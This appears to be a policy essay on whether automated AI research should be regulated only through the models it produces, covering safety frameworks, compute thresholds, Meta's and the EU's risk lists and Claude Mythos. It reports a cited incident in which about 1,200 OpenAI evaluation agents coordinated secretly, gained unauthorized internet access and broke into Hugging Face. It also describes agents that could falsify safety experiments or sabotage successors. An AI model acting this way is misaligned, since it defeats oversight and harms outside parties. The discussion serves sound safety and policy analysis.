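# Regulating automated AI research through its products: risk domains, compute thresholds and capability thresholds

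## Automated AI research and the case for regulating only its products

AI R&D automation means using AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. The work includes writing training code, running experiments, preparing data and choosing which ideas to test. AI companies have used their own models for parts of this work for years. By late 2026, the models were doing enough of it that lawmakers and company employees were debating whether it needs its own rules.

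People who take the downstream view think that acceleration, meaning a rise in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, matters only through the dangerous capabilities of the systems it produces. They conclude that rules should apply to those systems, and that existing tests for biological, cyber and similar dangers already cover most of what is needed.

### How much AI research AI now does

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, separates two skills that AI research needs: software engineering, which is writing the code for experiments and training runs, and research taste, which is judging which experiments are worth trying. The report calls AI R&D "automated" wherever anyone uses AI to speed it up, and "fully automated" only when AI systems run the entire process.

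Some of the most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and daily code output per engineer that quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Anthropic disclosed both numbers in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, according to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Code output is a poor proxy for research, though, because a company can write much more code without learning proportionally more.

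Anthropic tried to measure the research itself in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 task types. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each type. A separate Claude grader then placed the work on a scale that the research group Epoch AI had proposed, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise.

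Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to the Reuters story *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026). The story also reports that AI collaborated on more than 90% of the research work but ran no measured part of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

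The 26% is a company's estimate of its own work, graded by its own models, and it depends on how they apply the word "leads". Other evidence on research skill is mixed. Fist and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic's models improved performance on an open AI safety problem by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar time budget. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a test from the same summer with much less favorable results. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished conference papers and had the papers' human authors grade the output. The agents could engineer the experimental setup, but they ignored feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had obviously failed. The difference in tasks probably explains part of the gap. The safety problem had a numerical score to improve, and Salvaggio argues that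 recent gains are concentrated in tasks where a computer can check the answer.

How far automation has already sped up progress is a separate question. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation organization METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

### The rules the view relies on

Much of the relevant testing happens under safety frameworks, the policies developers publish on which risks they assess, when they assess them and what they do if a model crosses a threshold. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve companies had published a framework by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

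A company's framework typically covers a few risk domains, which are kinds of catastrophic harm such as biological weapons, cyber attack or loss of control. For each domain, the company describes a level of capability that would make severe harm markedly more likely. It then tests whether a model could contribute substantially to that harm, which is called a domain assessment. OpenAI uses two levels, "High" and "Critical". It does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

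Lawmakers also need a way to identify the models that deserve this attention, so that every student project isn't screened for bioweapons risk. One shortcut is a compute threshold, which applies legal duties to a model or its developer above a set amount of training computation, counted in operations (FLOP). One advantage is that before training begins, a developer already knows, at least roughly, how much computation the model will use. A general capability threshold instead applies duties or limits above a set level on some broad measure of ability that isn't tied to a single risk domain.

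Computation is only part of what makes a model capable, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same hardware. Effective compute takes account of both:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a company trains two models on 10²⁶ operations each, but uses methods four times as efficient for the second. The second model has four times the effective compute of the first, though the raw count is the same. Researchers can estimate the efficiency gain from test scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, does this and reports estimates that are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Better algorithms are one of the main things automated research would produce, so it matters a lot whether a rule counts raw or effective compute.

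Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before release or without any release. Anthropic's 30,000 agents are an example. Fist and colleagues warn that automation inside a leading company could widen the gap between the models it uses internally and those available to the public. A rule that takes effect only at release does not cover a model while it is used only internally.

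### The argument

Set out step by step, the downstream view has four premises.

1. Faster AI research harms people only through the systems it produces.
2. The listed risk domains cover the ways those systems could cause a catastrophe.
3. Compute thresholds or general capability thresholds bring every such system into scope.
4. Each system undergoes assessment before it can do harm.

If all four are true, AI R&D automation needs no separate category in a safety framework or a law.

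The reasoning resembles that behind drug approval. A drug regulator judges the medicine that a laboratory wants to sell, and has little reason to care how quickly the chemists found it. The reasoning is weaker for AI because developers often use a new model in their own laboratories, which drug makers don't do with a new drug.

The conclusion is somewhat narrower than it sounds, because premise 1 is about harm in general and premise 2 is only about catastrophe. If faster research put many people out of work, for instance, tests for bioweapons or cyber capabilities would not detect it. A defender can reply that frameworks of this kind exist to prevent catastrophes, and that other laws should deal with other harms. That seems fair, but it limits the view to catastrophic risk.

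The premises also differ in how much it would matter if they were false. Premise 1 concerns how harm reaches people. If it is false, no test of a finished model, however good, can be enough. The others concern how well existing rules work, and a lawmaker who found a gap in those rules could try to close it, for example by adding a risk domain or lowering a threshold. Premise 4 is a harder case because automation itself could undermine it. Assessments that were frequent enough at one rate of progress may be too infrequent at twice that rate.

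The view has strong practical advantages. A regulator who follows it can address recognizable harms, such as a model that helps a novice make a pathogen, without a theory of where faster research will lead. Such theories are weakly supported at present. Even Fist and colleagues, who want the US government to start preparing for automated research, concede that its risks are "hard to evaluate with existing evidence". By contrast, tests for biological and cyber dangers already exist, and companies have staff who run them.

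Regulating only the products also avoids having to define automation, which would be hard. The closest term in public debate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself and builds its successors. Some companies apply the term to any feedback from AI on model improvement, while others reserve it for AI that pursues self-improvement fully autonomously, according to an Associated Press explainer in Fortune, *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the reporters that a kind of recursive self-improvement has gone on for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the next. A rule based on the loose definition would cover nearly every company with a coding assistant, while one based on the strict definition would have covered none of the work that Anthropic measured in August 2026.

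Automation is also hard to measure. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mostly capability benchmarks, may not reflect real-world automation. They propose new metrics, including capital's share of AI R&D spending. Access to evidence is another obstacle. When METR assessed acceleration at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator enforcing a rule about speed would need the same kind of evidence and would have to argue over how to interpret it.

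Limiting automated research might also delay the benefits of more advanced AI, which Fist and colleagues say could include economic growth and new cures for diseases. Under the downstream view, a company may go as fast as it likes toward a model that passes its tests. Chan and colleagues also leave open whether automation speeds up dangerous capabilities more than it speeds up safety research. If safety research gained more, a limit on automation could backfire.

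These are good reasons to prefer rules on products, if those rules work. But they are not evidence for premise 1, because something can be hard to define and measure and still be dangerous.

### Who holds the view, and who rejects it

The downstream view is easiest to find in frameworks that don't list AI research as a danger. METR compared the twelve frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Six of them, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon, list automated AI research or self-improvement in some form. The other six, from Meta, G42, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA, do not. Of these, Meta's covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while xAI's and Naver's include loss of control, which might cover some of the same risks as a research category. Cohere's deals mostly with risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

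If a company's framework leaves out research automation, that is only weak evidence that the company holds the downstream view. The company might believe that its other tests are enough, or its models might have been able to do little research when it wrote the policy. The framework still puts the downstream view into practice, whether or not its writers would defend it.

Even the companies that list AI research as a risk domain keep much of the downstream form. METR describes the threat they share as AI models that accelerate AI development "by automating research at an expert-human level". This is a model capability, and evaluators can test for it much as they test for hacking skill. These companies have in effect added a domain to the list in premise 2. Anthropic also assesses automated R&D in a separate section of its risk reports, and METR examined that section in *Updated Review of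 "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

Legal texts also tie their thresholds to models. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to assess "whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and may also use other metrics. These texts do not show that lawmakers hold the downstream view, however. In a September 2026 letter, available from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety called coordinated initiatives to pace AI development "likely the only mechanisms" capable of preventing a catastrophe.

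Opponents of the downstream view want governments to be able to act on the speed of AI progress itself, for example through a speed threshold, a trigger set on the rate of AI progress or on AI's contribution to it. Their best-known statement is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 28, 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed it within a day, and Fist and colleagues give a count of over 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for a slowdown now. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,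 both signed, and both companies endorsed the letter. The signatories argue that government help is needed because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They give little argument for treating automation itself as a danger, but Fist and colleagues offer two possible reasons: automation could bring known dangers forward, leaving less time to build defenses, and it could reduce human oversight of the research. The signatories fear that capabilities will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". That wording still places the danger in the systems, as premise 1 does, so on this point they disagree with the downstream view mainly about premise 4, and whether anyone will have time to assess those systems before they can do harm.

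## Whether faster research does harm except through the systems it produces

The first premise of the downstream view is that faster AI research harms people only through the systems it produces. This premise depends on a distinction between the level of capability and the rate at which it rises. The level is what a model can do at a given time, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen. Domain assessments measure the level, which is enough if a given level is equally dangerous however quickly a company reached it.

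### The same model in three years or in three months

One way to check is to hold the model's capabilities fixed and change only the speed of the research. Suppose a company produces a model after three years of work. In a second scenario, the same company automates its research and produces the same model in three months. The two models have identical weights (the numbers that training produces), so they get the same score on every test. Is anything more dangerous in the fast scenario?

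Three years of progress in three months is a twelvefold speedup, far more than the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic, but some researchers take a speed close to it seriously. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers what might follow full automation. Its calculation depends on r, the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, growth in AI research labor outweighs diminishing returns and progress accelerates. Estimates from three subfields of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half, so three years of progress at today's pace would take less than four months.

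Those are large assumptions. A single frontier training run can already take three months or more, and a shortage of computing power for experiments might slow the research down. The thought experiment helps isolate the effect of speed, whether or not anything like it happens.

Faster research does not necessarily produce a model sooner. If the fast project starts 33 months later than the slow one, both models appear on the same day, and governments have had just as long to prepare. But they have had nearly three years less to watch weaker models and learn what to prepare for.

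### Less time to build defenses

Suppose that halfway to the final model, a weaker model first shows that AI can help design a particular kind of virus. A vaccine against that virus takes a year to develop and produce. In the slow version, 18 months remain, so the vaccine is ready six months before the final model. In the fast version, six weeks remain, so the vaccine is ready more than ten months after the final model. The final model is no more capable in the fast version, but releasing it would be much more dangerous.

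How much this matters depends on the domain. Chan, Winter and colleagues expect that AI could speed up attack and defense together in cybersecurity, where both are largely digital. Biological viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time. Fist and colleagues make a similar comparison. Defenders can use a new model to find and patch software flaws before attackers have access to it, as in Project Glasswing with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, but "patching" biology in advance looks much harder. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google likewise cites the difficulty of defending against some biological and chemical threats, and expects automated defenses to help against cyber attacks.

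AI improves quickly where a computer can check the results, and Chan, Winter and colleagues think that progress in biology might depend more on slow and costly feedback from the real world. Capability could therefore accelerate less in biology, the domain with the slowest defenses. This is a guess about relative speeds, and relying on it would be risky.

A shortage of time isn't always dangerous, either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes two conditions that are easy to confuse:

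1. Important capability changes reach deployment more often than people can assess and respond to them.
2. Capability grows faster than people's means of controlling it.

Only the second condition means the gap between capability and control is widening. Suppose new models appear every month and each upgrade to the safeguards takes three months. If every upgrade is good enough for the next six months of progress, the company is not falling behind, even though the first condition holds. Existing restrictions may also already cover a new capability.

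The downstream reply is that the harm in the vaccine example still depends on the model's capability, because someone has to use the model to make the virus. A biological assessment would detect that capability, and the company could withhold the model until the vaccine was ready. This is a good reply for one company with one model, but it is weaker if a rival releases an equivalent model in the meantime or someone steals the first one. It also assumes that the company knows how far along the vaccine is, which it can't learn by testing the model. The test would show the capability, but not that faster research had made it more dangerous.

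Some defenses take so long to prepare that work on them would have to start before any test gave a warning. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) states that most safety practices need over two years of preparation. A company could finish that preparation during three years of research, but not if the same research took only three months.

### Less human understanding of the work

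In the slow version, people designed many of the experiments and saw what went wrong. AI agents did most of this in the fast version, and few employees may be able to explain why the training method works. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that people could lose the opportunities and expertise they need to find problems.

Automation causes this loss, and speed only makes it worse. A company could automate nearly all its research without progressing any faster if it used the AI to replace its staff. Clymer and colleagues organize their paper around this distinction between automation and speed, drawing on a two-day workshop with 20 participants from research, industry, civil society and policymaking.

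They first describe risks from the automated process itself. People may oversee the work less effectively and miss accidents or misuse. AI agents with unintended goals might falsify safety experiments, sabotage successor models or use the company's computers for unauthorized research. They say these risks matter by the time AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering", which they define as the point at which the company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers.

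The other risks come from rapid progress. Safety measures and governments may lag behind new capabilities, and dangerous capabilities may spread. A stolen model that can do AI research is a particular worry, because it could keep improving after the theft. AI crosses the threshold for these risks when agents can reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the training compute that leading developers use. Clymer and colleagues think AI may never cross this second threshold.

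The two groups of risks call for different precautions. To address risks from the automated process, Clymer and colleagues want developers to understand the safety-critical details of their own systems and to detect agents that misuse computing power. To address risks from rapid advance, they want developers to tell their governments promptly about new catastrophic risks and to protect their software from theft. A limit on speed alone would leave the risks from the automated process largely in place.

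A defender of the downstream view can reply that ignorance doesn't hurt anyone by itself. Two models with identical weights have the same tendencies, including any dangerous defects, whoever did the research. The harm comes when a model acts on such a defect.

This is true, but decision-makers cannot compare two versions of history. They have one model and a set of test scores, and they can rely on those scores only as far as they understand the training and the tests. If AI agents prepared the training data, wrote the tests and summarized the results, a passing score is weaker evidence of safety. Chan and colleagues, in their earlier paper on measuring automation, describe this as a gap between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Testing the model alone would not reveal that gap. This seems a more serious problem for the downstream view than a shortage of time,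 because that view depends on trustworthy tests.

The harm may also come from a system other than the finished product. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI had about 1,200 internal agents complete cyber evaluations, supposedly in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. The capabilities of AI systems caused this harm while the systems were still inside the company, so Premise 1 covers the case only if "the systems it produces" includes unreleased models.

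### A larger private lead

Suppose the company's nearest rival follows the same path three months behind. In the slow version, the leader is about a twelfth of the path ahead when it finishes. In the fast version, the rival is only starting by then, so the same three-month delay amounts to three years of ordinary progress.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly warns that companies with a small edge in technical skill could gain a large edge in effective capabilities and power. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, that could be dangerous because checks within and between states and companies work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmaneuver everyone else. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and people with secret access to a powerful model might use it to persuade key decision-makers. Fist and colleagues call such risks speculative,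 but point out that companies have abused great power before. In the 17th century, the Dutch East India Company killed, enslaved or expelled most of the people of the Banda Islands to gain a monopoly on nutmeg.

Those who favor regulating automated research through its products reply that a company needs some means of exercising power. If it used its model to hack a government or manipulate voters, it would be using a capability that evaluators can test for. Google already has a risk domain for harmful manipulation.

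But domain assessments are mostly about what outsiders could do with a model. Google says its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, are enough for insider misuse in its weapons, cyber and manipulation domains. Those controls would do little if the company's leaders misused the model. For companies whose models can automate AI research, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends controls strong enough that even the chief executive could not get around the rules on internal use.

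A company could also gain a great deal of power lawfully, by making better products and discoveries than anyone else. No test of the model by itself, including tests for bioweapons or hacking, would detect this danger, because it depends on what everyone else has. A model could make a company dominant if no one else had it, but would give the company little advantage over rivals that had it too. A regulator would therefore have to compare the company's best internal model with those of its rivals and with models available to the public.

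The lead might not last. In OpenAI's November 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Chan, Winter and colleagues also think that spreading technology could help preserve checks on power. Both points are more reassuring when rivals have years to catch up.

### Harm in anticipation of a system

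In all three cases so far, an AI system plays a part in the harm, but in at least one other case it might not. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that if a state seemed likely to gain a decisive advantage from an intelligence explosion, its rivals might take or threaten preemptive action. A government could attack a data center because of the system it expected the research there to produce, even if that system didn't exist yet and every existing model had passed its tests.

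Other examples are milder. In their paper on measurement, Chan and colleagues say rapid progress could push officials into overly broad or unenforceable restrictions, although it could also prompt useful reforms. Fist and colleagues worry about a political backlash that leads to broad bans on new data centers.

A defender of the downstream view can set the milder cases aside, since the view is about catastrophe, but preemptive war is harder to dismiss. Replying that the attack is still about an AI system would stretch "through the systems it produces" to cover systems that people have only imagined. The defender would do better to concede the exception and argue that diplomacy is the right way to deal with it. There is little evidence that such an attack is likely, and a rule on AI research in one country might not reassure its rivals.

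### Why developers list AI research separately

The reasons AI companies give for listing fast research as a separate risk mostly don't suggest that they think it is dangerous in itself. The same is true of the concerns many AI researchers raise. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 18 transcripts included the concern that automation would amplify all other AI risks, in which case the harm would come through those risks. The fear that AI would outpace people's ability to understand or control it came up in 17, and concentration of power in 6.

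Amazon focuses most narrowly on harm from the systems that automated research produces. Its framework sets the threshold at AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the work on frontier models "that will pose severe risk", with enhanced weapons and cyber methods as examples. Taken literally, this definition excludes a model that automates all research on harmless models. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, also tie automated AI research to weapons and cyber risks. They tested whether Nova Premier could devise research strategies to speed up its own development, and judged that it did not exceed Amazon's threshold.

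Anthropic says that AI R&D alone could speed up progress until all the threats it lists "(and more) develop very quickly". Most of that harm would come through the systems the research produces, but "and more" implies dangers that may not be on the list, which is a problem for premise 2. Anthropic is also concerned about rapid disruption to the global balance of power, and it sets a numerical threshold on the rate of progress for the AI R&D category. Such disruption depends on who has the technology and how suddenly they get it, so a list of dangerous capabilities would not capture it.

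OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates self-improvement from other kinds of autonomy because it needs different tests and because it risks "a hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities". At the "Critical" level, OpenAI's concern is that new capabilities and risks could emerge too quickly for its current oversight to identify and manage them. The harm would still come from those capabilities, but OpenAI doubts that its usual checks would find them in time, which is mainly a difficulty for premise 4.

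OpenAI may soon change this framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company planned to revise it and wanted safeguards that covered all of training as well as deployment. It had temporarily slowed its scaling to strengthen its safeguards.

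Google treats machine learning research capabilities as a "cross-cutting risk factor" that could lead to harm through misuse, misaligned models or structural risks. It says these capabilities could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks in general. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes models that could accelerate AI research "to potentially destabilizing levels". Google expects acceleration to come more from groups of models built into its workflows than from any one model. If so, evaluators who test one model at a time could underestimate what the models can do together. Google may use its own research progress as well as test results to judge whether its models have reached these levels, because it doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort into machine learning research than it does.

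### What is left of the premise

Premise 1 is false in its strict form, which says that how dangerous a model is depends only on its own capabilities. The same model can be much more dangerous if vaccines are not ready, if nobody understands how it works or if only one company has it. A weaker form is much more plausible. It says that almost every catastrophe that faster research might cause would come about through the capabilities of some AI system, whether a finished product or a model used inside the company. Preemptive attack is the clearest exception.

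The weaker form of this claim supports aiming rules at AI systems, but it doesn't show that testing those systems is enough, because the harm they do can also depend on how quickly they arrive. A regulator could keep the downstream approach and still require companies to report on the state of defenses, how well their staff understand the research, and how far their internal models are ahead of everyone else's. This wouldn't require a limit on the speed of research, but the faster capability grows, the more often the reports would need updating.

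## Biological and cyber assessments

Premise 2 of the downstream view is that the listed risk domains cover the ways AI systems could cause a catastrophe. This is easiest to defend for misuse. People knew that pathogens and computer attacks were dangerous long before AI could help with either, so AI companies had a good idea of what to test for. But for the premise to hold, evaluators must be able to detect a large rise in danger, and the list must not leave out any catastrophic risk.

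### How Meta gets from a catastrophe to a decision

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026 describes the steps of a domain assessment in unusual detail. It replaced the framework that METR had compared with other companies' policies, and it adds loss of control to the domains Meta already covered. Meta starts from the outcomes it wants to prevent and works backward to capabilities it can test, because it believes catastrophic outcomes change less over time than model capabilities do.

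An outcome must meet four criteria to be on Meta's list. Meta must be able to describe a plausible path to it, including at least one scenario that Meta can simulate. The harm must be catastrophic. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost without general-purpose AI. Its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

One of Meta's three cyber outcomes is that AI finds and reliably exploits critical zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws the software's developers don't know about) in popular software, causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Meta then describes a threat scenario, a set of real-world events that could lead to this outcome. In the scenario, an AI system finds and exploits flaws that a team of human experts would need a month or more to find, and does so in much less time or for much less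 money than anyone could without frontier AI. Meta derives from this scenario an enabling capability that the model would need, which is the ability to reliably find and exploit vulnerabilities in large, real code bases.

The tests start with easy "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Meta scores them by pass@10, the probability that the model solves a challenge at least once in ten independent attempts. If its chance of success on a single attempt is p, then:

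pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

A model that scores below 75% in every category gets the lowest rating, "moderate or lower", and Meta does not test it on harder attacks. If every challenge in a category were equally difficult, a model would reach 75% by succeeding on only 13% of single attempts. Meta provisionally rates a model "high" if it reaches 75% in any category, and won't deploy it as planned until evaluators have tested it on more realistic tasks. For the zero-day outcome, the "high" rating stands if the model produces working code that exploits a critical vulnerability in popular software.

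Evaluators typically test a version of the model without safeguards to estimate the most risk it could pose. A "high" rating means that deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. A "critical" rating means that even continued development could do so, or that deployment could uniquely enable the scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk. Meta's 2025 framework mainly used the stricter "uniquely enable" standard, so models can now reach the upper levels more easily. However, Meta previously would stop developing a "critical" model and would not release a "high" one, whereas it can now proceed in both cases once safeguards reduce the risk to that of a "moderate" model.

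As a result, much more depends on how good the safeguards are. For biology, Meta gives an illustrative standard based on BioTIER, a test that includes information useful for developing biological weapons. The model should refuse or respond safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under a typical range of adversarial attacks. A model could therefore meet the standard while giving unsafe answers to up to 60% of those attacks. Meta says it may require more where the risk is greater.

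In the last step, Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk considers the remaining risk. Either can approve deployment or ask for more tests or better safeguards, so the company makes the final decision about its own model.

Meta's biological assessments follow the same steps, but Meta has not published a score that would count as dangerous ability. Some threat scenarios involve small groups with little expertise who want to make known weapons, and others involve experts with extensive resources who want to develop new ones. Evaluators may use automated tests, studies with human participants, and red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help out of the model. Where possible, they compare the results with what experts in the field can do.

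### Research automation in Meta's framework

Meta does include research automation, listing "Autonomous AI R&D" as an enabling capability under loss of control, with its own tests. In Meta's scenario, AI development accelerates until new capabilities emerge faster than the company can evaluate them, and it can no longer tell whether a model is safe before deploying it. The downstream view depends on evaluating models before deployment, so this entry bears mainly on premise 4.

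Meta's published examples of capabilities that enable biological or cyber attacks do not include research automation, which could leave a gap. If Meta released the weights of a model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at virology, an outsider could use it to help build a second model that specialized in viruses, and would have no reason to run Meta's tests on the result. Before an open release, Meta trains the model further in a dangerous domain to see how capable an outsider could make it. But those tests measure the capabilities of the modified model, and the second model might be better. Few outsiders have enough computing power to try this, so the gap probably matters little at present. Amazon's framework, which ties automated research to weapons and cyber methods, comes closer to covering it.

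Meta also makes two promises relevant to acceleration. The first is to regularly assess the catastrophic risk from models it uses internally and, "as appropriate", give the relevant authorities a summary in an internal-use risk report. The second is to provide "expedited updates" if it identifies "any unprecedentedly rapid increase in capabilities" in the areas the framework covers.

The second promise is in effect a small speed threshold inside a policy that otherwise deals with what models can do. It is vague, because Meta doesn't say how rapid the increase must be or how soon the update would follow. It also covers only the listed areas, so a sudden gain in another dangerous ability would not count. And if rapid progress became normal, it would no longer be unprecedented and so would not trigger an update.

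### The European Union's list

The European Commission released its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on July 10, 2025, as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act, according to the Georgetown University think tank CSET. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models. A company that signs it must always assess four "specified systemic risks":

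1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
2. loss of control
3. cyber offence
4. harmful manipulation

The company must also search for other systemic risks. It starts from five broad types, such as risks to public health and to society as a whole, and considers examples including major accidents and concentration of power. It then examines the nature and sources of each possible risk to decide which ones its model poses. This includes whether a risk could materialize too quickly for mitigations to keep up.

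The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as one of 14 model capabilities that are possible sources of risk. It is not one of the four specified risks, but under the Code's description of loss of control, such risks may emerge from a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". Companies have to define measurable tiers for each specified risk, based on what models can do. They also have to consider research automation when they look for risks, but the Code doesn't require separate tiers for it.

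| Danger or capability | Meta | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Listed domain | Specified risk |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | For further study | Specified risk |
| Cyber attack | Listed domain | Specified risk |
| Loss of control | Listed domain | Specified risk |
| Harmful manipulation | Only fraud and scams, under cyber | Specified risk |
| Control of drones and other machines | For further study | Possible source of risk |
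| Concentration of power | Not listed | Example to consider |
| Automated AI research | Enabling capability, under loss of control | Possible source of risk, also mentioned under loss of control |

Both lists treat automated research as a possible cause of harm rather than a kind of harm, which fits the downstream view. But they differ on manipulation and nuclear weapons, though both lists cover catastrophic or systemic risks. Meta leaves nuclear weapons for later because it thinks the main obstacle is getting the materials, which a model can't supply. Meta may be right, but its reasoning shows that each list depends on its writers' judgment about which dangers are realistic.

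### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

The best evidence for the downstream view comes from Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic found the model's cyber abilities in testing and then decided not to release it to the public. Anthropic had made an early version available to its own staff on February 24, 2026, and announced that decision six weeks later, on April 7.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model found nearly all of the vulnerabilities without human guidance.

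An attacker who finds a software flaw must also work out how to exploit it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test of this skill. Evaluators gave Mythos Preview crashes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had discovered in the browser Firefox 147, and it had to turn them into an attack that could read and copy a secret. Mythos Preview scored 84%, far above Opus 4.6's 15.2%, according to *Firefox 147*, an online summary of the results. The evaluators had removed some of the browser's defenses, so this does not mean that Mythos could take over an ordinary user's computer 84% of the time. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this ability to exploit flaws was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model.

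Outside evaluators also found a large improvement. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, though the network had no active defenders. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits.

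Anthropic gave defenders access to the model through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it generally. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits so that the partners and other organizations could look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code.

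With Mythos, Anthropic built a much more dangerous model, found the danger through tests in a known domain and limited who could use the model, which is the sequence the downstream view predicts. Anthropic attributed the jump in general capability to advances that human researchers made without much help from AI. So Mythos is not an example of automated research producing a dangerous model, but the same cyber tests could have found the danger if AI agents had made those advances.

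A model like Mythos would probably have triggered Meta's rules as well. Mythos solved every challenge that Anthropic gave it from the public benchmark Cybench, the sort of test Meta uses in its first stage. It also wrote working exploits for unknown vulnerabilities in major software, an ability Meta checks for in its more realistic tests. Meta would then have had to show that its safeguards were good enough before deploying the model.

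Anthropic's safety policy, however, did not require the restriction, as the company says in a footnote to the system card. Testing produced the evidence, but Anthropic acted on it voluntarily, and a company under more commercial pressure could have released the model without breaking a similar policy. A defender of the downstream view can reply that this is a reason to make the rules on products binding.

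Restricting access also did not fix the flaws by itself. Davison (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. Anthropic keeps a public record of the flaws it has found in open-source software. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in that record by early November, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. The true number of repairs is higher because the record leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing*.

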